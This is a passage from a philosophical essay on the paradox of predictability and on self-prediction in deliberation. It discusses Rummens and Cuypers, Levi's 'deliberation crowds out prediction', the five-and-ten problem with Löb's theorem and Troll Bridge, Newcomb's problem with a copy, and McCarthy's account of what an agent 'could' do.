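Rummens and Cuypers name Lewis and Richardson, Good, and L. D. Roberts as writers who thought the paradox had something to do with limits on how fast the predictor and the agent can calculate. They take these writers to have in mind a kind of race, won by whichever side calculates faster. The predictor says 0 but secretly works out that the agent will therefore choose 1. If the agent discovers this second prediction, it switches to 0, so the predictor needs a third, and so on until the agent has to act. Rummens and Cuypers consider three ways to understand the race.

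If each calculation takes some time, whether the predictor or the agent finishes first depends on the details of the two systems. But embedded predictability fails if, for each predictor, there is some agent that it cannot predict, and a fast enough agent meets that condition. Lewis and Richardson had already conceded this point. Rummens and Cuypers want the stronger conclusion that a single event can be unpredictable for every possible predictor.

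If both sides calculate infinitely fast, the predictions alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and never settle. This is the equation P = not-P again. The predictor has to fall back on its default of 0, and the agent chooses 1.

The predictor is always right only if it is infinitely fast and the agent is not. If the agent needs a fifth of a second to change its mind, the predictor can wait until a tenth of a second before the vote and then announce what the agent is about to do. It will be right, but only because the agent no longer has time to react. If the agent were faster, the predictor would have to wait even longer, until its announcement hardly counted as a prediction.

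Rummens and Cuypers block all three versions by requiring the predictor to deliver its prediction at t1, a definite interval before t2. The agent then doesn't need to outcalculate anyone. It only has to read a digit and do the opposite before t2, which a very simple circuit could do. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, agrees that computing speed is irrelevant once the predictor has to reveal its prediction, because the prediction then comes before the action and helps to cause it.

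This refutes Good if, as Rummens and Cuypers report, he used speed to explain why defiant agents escape revealed predictions. It does not answer Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven. Rummens and Cuypers consider the difference between Scriven's version and theirs unimportant, because in both the agent does the opposite of what is predicted (A = not-P). But their agent only has to read the prediction, whereas Scriven's has to calculate it, and Lewis and Richardson objected that Scriven's agent might not be able to finish the calculation.

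It also does not refute the argument that an agent cannot compute its own choice before making it, which concerns a different question. A self-predictor has to compute the answer itself, in its own computing time. In the earlier numerical example, the agent takes one second to decide but ten to simulate itself deciding, so it has no forecast to defy. The same would be true of an agent that never wanted to defy anything. Defiance becomes relevant if the fast outside machine tells the agent its forecast after 0.1 seconds. The agent then has 0.9 seconds to respond, and whether the forecast is correct depends on that response.

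### Later explanations

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács objects that Rummens and Cuypers overlook the case where the predictor and the agent are the same. Takács applies MacKay's argument to a man called Peter, whose computer forecasts his decision from the state of his brain and shows him the forecast. As with the hotel guest, reading the forecast may make it out of date, and Takács concludes that self-prediction is impossible.

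Takács is right that this case needs separate treatment, but the argument does not show that it is impossible. If the laws and the recorded state really imply a certain decision, they still imply it when we add that Peter has read the forecast, because adding a premise never makes a valid inference invalid. The forecast can become obsolete only if the calculation left out the effect of reading it. Takács adds that Peter can always contradict the forecast, but that assumes the defiant agent again.

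Ismael instead denies that any system inside the universe could have all the information needed for a perfect prediction. In Newtonian physics, there could always be an object unknown to the predictor whose force would change the outcome. The predictor therefore needs to know that nothing else exists, and Ismael argues that it cannot learn this from inside the universe. In special relativity, influences that were too far away to reach the predictor before it made its prediction can still reach the agent before it acts.

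Chris Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that a predictor could correctly guess that it had missed nothing. It would then have all the correct data without knowing that it did, and the paradox would return. Dorst's own solution, which Ismael proposed in 2016 and later abandoned, is that the laws of nature are summaries of everything that happens. Because the failed prediction is part of what happens, the predictor cannot have had the correct summary beforehand. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think that no limit on the predictor's knowledge is needed to resolve the paradox. They compare it to saying "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast" and adding that you will choose not to because you heard this, which is incoherent whatever the speaker knows.

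An example in Syrakos's *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (2024) shows where the calculation breaks down even if all the data are correct. A sealed room contains a row of toppling dominoes and a computer that simulates everything in the room, including itself. The last domino will fall unless a heavy block props it up. The computer must state its prediction by moving the block with a mechanical arm, placing it where it props the domino up if the prediction is that the domino will fall, and where it does not if the prediction is that the domino will stand. The simulation proceeds normally until it reaches the moment when the arm moves. It cannot continue without the block's new position, which depends on the simulation's own unfinished result. If the computer starts from a guess, each run reverses the result of the one before. Dorst's lucky guesser would get stuck in the same way,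 so the paradox does not seem to require a new theory of laws.

Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof about the halting problem, in an argument that Takács describes in detail and supports. If an agent can run a predictor's method on itself, it can then do the opposite of what the method predicts, as the decider in Lloyd's theorem does. Gijsbers concludes that even a predictor outside the universe would fail if it used the same method. According to Takács, Rummens replied that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents.

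Syrakos objects more specifically that the halting problem sets no time limit, whereas the paradox is about an action at a known time. As with Lloyd's dog, the deadline makes the outcome computable, because an outside observer could simulate the universe up to t2, taking as long as necessary. To defy the result, the agent would have to complete the same simulation before t2, but the simulation would have to include the agent's own attempt to run it. The agent's limited computing time helps explain the outcome here, though it doesn't when the prediction is revealed.

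Ismael rejects Lloyd's appeal to computation even for self-prediction. She argues that if you could simulate your decision beforehand, you could use the result as a reason to decide differently. That is true if you get the result in time, but it does not explain why you get no result when the choice is hard. She offers a different account of why the future seems open. If someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks that you similarly cannot be wrong about what you have decided, whatever it is, so your evidence does not restrict your choice.

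### Take-it-or-leave-it control

Some compatibilists have hoped that the paradox leaves room for freedom in a deterministic universe. Syrakos, who would like people to have a free will that physics does not determine, thinks it helps neither side. He writes that the paradox arises "not because determinism allows some freedom, but because it does not ...". The laws that govern the dominoes rule out both outcomes that would count as a correct prediction.

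Rummens and Cuypers also deny that unpredictability amounts to freedom. It is not sufficient, because a machine that defies every revealed prediction is unpredictable in this sense without being free. It is not necessary either, as their example of helping a neighbour with a shed showed, and this counts against Takács's proposal that an act is free only if no predictor could calculate it in advance.

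Rummens and Cuypers suggest that how an agent responds to a prediction is what matters. People usually defy some predictions and conform to others. They may reject a prediction if they also learn of a good reason to do so, and otherwise they can accept it. Rummens and Cuypers call this take-it-or-leave-it control. For example, a voter might learn that a campaign made a prediction to manipulate people, and vote the other way. Another might discover that the prediction relied on a social influence on their preferences, and reconsider those preferences. This kind of control is compatible with determinism because the process that weighs the reasons can itself be deterministic.

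They conjecture that this take-it-or-leave-it control is an essential part of free agency, at least as compatibilists understand it, but leave the argument for later. The control cannot be all there is to freedom, because a few lines of code could have it. A programmer could make a program defy a forecast only when a second input is 1, and the program would not understand any reason for rejecting the forecast.

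## An agent reasoning about its own decision

People who are still choosing often have a good idea of what they will choose. A diner who usually orders the soup might put the chance of ordering it tonight at 90 percent and still read the menu before deciding. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought that a rational agent choosing among some options should assign no probability to any of them. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. The thesis covers only the agent's own current choice, so Levi would let the diner assign a probability to next week's order, and let the waiter assign one to tonight's.

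### Odds on one's own choice

The main argument for the thesis relies on a traditional way of measuring belief. If someone considers 70 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, their probability of rain is 0.7. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's case that this method fails for bets on one's own actions. Suppose the soup is worth $4 more to the diner than the salad, and someone offers a bet on the salad that costs $10 and pays $15. The diner can buy the bet, order the salad and make $5, which outweighs the $4 lost by missing the soup. A bet that costs $4 and pays $6 has the same odds, but its $2 gain is too small to make up for that loss. The diner takes the first bet and refuses the second, so no betting rate measures how likely the diner thinks they are to order the salad.

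*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) restates Levi's own version, which uses a bet on the option the diner prefers. The bet pays $1 if the diner orders the soup. The diner can pay any price up to $1 for the bet, order the soup as planned and lose nothing, so by the betting measure the diner is certain of ordering the soup. But Levi also holds that an option is not available to an agent who is certain of not taking it. The salad is then no longer an option, and neither is any inferior option in any decision, so the rules of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up the probabilities that agents assign to their own choices.

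Rabinowicz objects that buying the bet is not the same as ordering the soup. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if she might not swerve. Similarly, a diner who might not order the soup has a reason to pay less than $1 for the bet. Levi answers that the diner controls the combination of buying the bet and ordering the soup, so this doubt does not arise. He says that a person who does have the doubt is betting on the choice rather than making it.

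Rabinowicz concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its options, because the offer of a bet changes what the agent is likely to do. He concludes that betting rates do not always measure belief. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet would destroy his confidence, but he was still confident before the bet. The philosopher James M. Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), also blames a flawed model of how to measure belief. These replies defeat the betting argument unless one defines probability as a betting rate.

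Levi's 2007 position is milder than his slogan. He says an agent could assign these probabilities without contradiction, but that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Spohn argued similarly that agents choose the option they like most, however probable it is. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to have the soup, so I should have it" is always bad reasoning. But a probability can be useful without being a reason for the choice. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save time by giving little thought to unattractive options that it is unlikely to take. Hájek cites a model by Brian Skyrms in which an agent deliberates by revising these probabilities. It repeatedly raises the probability of options that look better than its current mixture of options, until one option is almost certain.

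Refusing to assign probabilities to one's own choices also has the awkward consequence of ruling out probabilities for some other events. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to going to Iraq, he may not assign one to her worrying either.

Hájek's reply to Levi also depends on the time that thinking takes. An agent may be certain that it will choose the best option but need time to work out which option that is, and until then it cannot rule out the others. The speed argument concerns the same interval, during which an agent facing a hard choice cannot become certain of its decision by simulating itself. But an agent that has ordered the soup on 18 of its last 20 visits can almost immediately put the probability of soup at about 0.9. Like the rule that predicted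 Lloyd's lunches, a prediction from this record skips the steps of tonight's deliberation, so it can be wrong.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, ask why the agent should not use such a record, since a digital assistant with access to the agent's purchases and restaurant bookings could. They answer that when someone asks what you are going to order, you consider the menu rather than your history, just as you consider the weather rather than your state of mind when someone asks whether you believe it is raining. They also think that much of the dispute is about words, because Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, while Levi's side does not. Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, but this does not require the agent to have no opinion. The diner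 who remembers ordering soup on 18 of 20 visits has an opinion by either side's definition.

In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that you can reasonably be certain of a choice you have not yet made. Suppose you are considering whether to adopt a child. A close friend is confident that you will, and you trust the friend's judgment completely. You have not decided, because you do not yet see the reasons for adopting as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you have no cause to doubt the forecast, and if anything you trust it more. Hieronymi distinguishes the question of whether you will adopt, which evidence bears on, from the question of whether to adopt, which the merits of adopting bear on. A decision requires only that the outcome depend on it, and you can be certain that you will adopt without making the mistake of thinking it will happen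 whatever you decide.

Hieronymi's example is compatible with the speed argument because the certainty comes from a friend, not from a simulation. It also shows that for knowledge of its own choice to be harmless, an agent must judge each option independently of whether it expects to take it. You judge not adopting by what it would be like, however confident you are that you will adopt. A program that evaluates its options purely by logical deduction may be unable to separate that judgment from its prediction of what it will do.

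### The five-and-ten problem

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including agents that are part of the world they reason about. One of its standard puzzles, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2018), is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take $5 or $10, and it receives whatever it takes. It knows this rule and also knows its own program. The program searches, up to some limit, for proofs of statements of the form

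"if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y".

If it proves such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

This looks like a safe way to get $10. But in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is automatically true whenever P is false. Let S be the statement

"if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

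If the agent proves S, it takes the $5, which is the worse option, without believing anything false. The first half of S is true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because the agent does not take the $10.

So far this shows only that a proof of S would make S true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that the proof exists. The theorem concerns formal systems strong enough for arithmetic. If such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then it also proves S. The agent can establish the required premise from its own program:

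1. Suppose S has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It therefore gets $5 and does not take the $10.
4. Both halves of S are therefore true.

By Löb's theorem, S is provable. If the search is long enough to reach the proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Vladimir Slepnev described a remedy in a 2011 forum post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe". His agent used a hypothetical device that could determine whether a statement has a proof, but the idea also works for an agent that can search for proofs only up to a limit.

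Suppose this agent finds a proof that it will not take the $10. It then takes the $10. Its run is a finite calculation that the same formal system can check step by step, so the system also proves that the agent takes the $10. This is a contradiction, so if the system is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof.

This also prevents the agent from finding a proof of S. According to S, taking the $10 yields $0, but under the payment rule it yields $10. Both can hold only if the agent does not take the $10, so a few more lines would turn a proof of S into a proof that the agent does not take the $10. If the agent searches slightly further for proofs about its actions than for proofs about payoffs, it would find this longer proof first and take the $10. A consistent agent therefore finds no proof of S and takes the $10 in the ordinary way.

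The remedy makes the agent contrapredictive towards itself, since it would do the opposite of anything it proved about its own choice. A consistent agent never has to do this, because the rule keeps it from finding such a proof. The choice is still predictable, since anyone can run the program and see that it takes the $10. A full record of the run also proves that the agent does not take the $5, but that proof is longer than any the agent examines before choosing. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that if an agent is free to choose, its action cannot always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and no randomness in its choice. For the five-and-ten agent, this limit applies only to its own predictions before it acts.

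The remedy can fail if an agent's axioms are inconsistent, because the agent might prove that it will never do something disastrous and then do it. The rule also blocks only proofs that the agent will not act, and the agent can sometimes prove a misleading conditional without such a proof. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) gives an example. An agent gets 0 for staying put. Crossing a bridge earns it 10 if its proof system is consistent, but if the system is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.

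Suppose the agent proves "if I cross, I get −10". It could then cross only if it also proved either that it would not cross, which triggers the rule, or that crossing has a higher payoff than staying. The second proof would give crossing two different payoffs, which together imply that the agent does not cross. In both cases the agent crosses even though its system implies that it won't, so the system is inconsistent and the troll destroys the bridge. The conditional is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. As a result, the agent stays off a safe bridge. It never proves that it will not cross, so the rule never makes it cross. Slepnev's rule thus solves the five-and-ten problem without giving a general account of what would happen if the agent did something else.

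### Newcomb's problem with a copy

Newcomb's problem also requires reasoning about an option one may not take. An extremely reliable predictor lets you take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already made its forecast, so taking both boxes seems to gain you an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. But people who take only the opaque box almost always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both almost always leave with $1,000.

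Levi denied that this is a proper decision problem. Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance that the predictor expects you to take one box, and that you will take one box with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. These figures imply a probability of 0.58 that you will take one box (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Under Levi's thesis you may not assign a probability to your own choice, but people who reject the thesis still have to decide how many boxes to take.

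The computer scientist Scott Aaronson chooses one box. He argues that to predict a hard choice reliably, the predictor may have to run a simulation that amounts to a copy of you. The copy faces what seems to be the same choice, so you cannot tell whether you are the copy or the original. If you are the copy, your choice determines what the predictor puts in the opaque box, so taking one box gains the original $1,000,000. If you are the original, taking one box costs you $1,000. Someone who cares only about the original's winnings should therefore take one box if the chance of being the copy is greater than 1 in 1,001. This argument does not require a choice to affect the past, since the copy chooses before the predictor fills the box.

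A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the copy finds when it opens the box. This question leads to the objection that the argument assumes the copy wants the original to be rich. A selfish copy that expects to vanish after choosing gains nothing from the original's million. A selfish person who doesn't know whether they are the copy or the original could then reason that their choice makes no difference to them if they are the copy, and that taking both boxes gains them $1,000 if they are the original.

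Aaronson replied that the possibility of being the copy should change what you do but not what you want, which is still for the original to benefit. He saw that this conflicts with a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact replica of him and will punish the replica unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil has a reason to surrender in case he is the replica, but only if the replica cares about its own suffering. Aaronson accepted that he could not endorse both arguments without finding an essential difference between the cases. He suggested that it makes sense to focus on the original's reward because Newcomb's problem specifies no other. This seems too convenient, since leaving the copy's reward unspecified gives a selfish copy no reason to care about someone else's money. His argument does work for a person who would want the original to benefit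 even if they turned out to be the copy.

### What "could" means

The five-and-ten agent goes wrong because it has no reliable way to reason about actions it could take but won't. The mechanism McCarthy proposed, which lists its options before choosing, can do this because a function called Result gives the situation each action would lead to. In his example, one action would leave "greedy John" with $2 million and another with $1 million. Since John prefers to be richer, the theory implies that he takes the first action. The theory still includes the other action and its result, and on this account that is what it means to say that John could have taken it.

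Result applies to actions whether or not the agent performs them, so a proof that John will not take the smaller sum doesn't imply that taking it would have left him with nothing. The five-and-ten agent can make this mistake because it works out its payoffs from ordinary conditionals about what it does. McCarthy's approach requires someone to supply Result. He says that the situations it describes are only approximate, and that inventing the right kind of approximation is part of the problem of building human-level AI.

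McCarthy also notices a narrower use of the word "can". People discard options with obviously bad consequences before they compare the rest, which is why someone may say, "I could do that, but I really can't."

In *The Ultimate Source*, Yudkowsky similarly describes the options in a decision as actions that a person's planning process labels "primitively reachable". He thinks the feeling of freedom comes from these labels together with not knowing which option one will choose. This feeling can therefore be absent when a jail cell takes options away, or when a decision is so overwhelmingly forced that the person never feels uncertain about it.

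An agent's failure to predict its own decision explains its uncertainty about what it will do, but not why it has options. People cannot predict exactly when they will next sneeze, yet sneezing does not feel like a free choice, because they are not comparing times to sneeze. In McCarthy's example of noughts and crosses, one program compares the possible moves, while another looks up the same moves in a table. An observer can predict both equally well, but only the first has options in McCarthy's sense.

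Yudkowsky's account handles Hieronymi's cases less well. Someone may be certain that they will marry their partner and still decide to do so, without feeling forced. They lack the uncertainty that Yudkowsky's account requires, but they can still consider not marrying and reject it for their own reasons.
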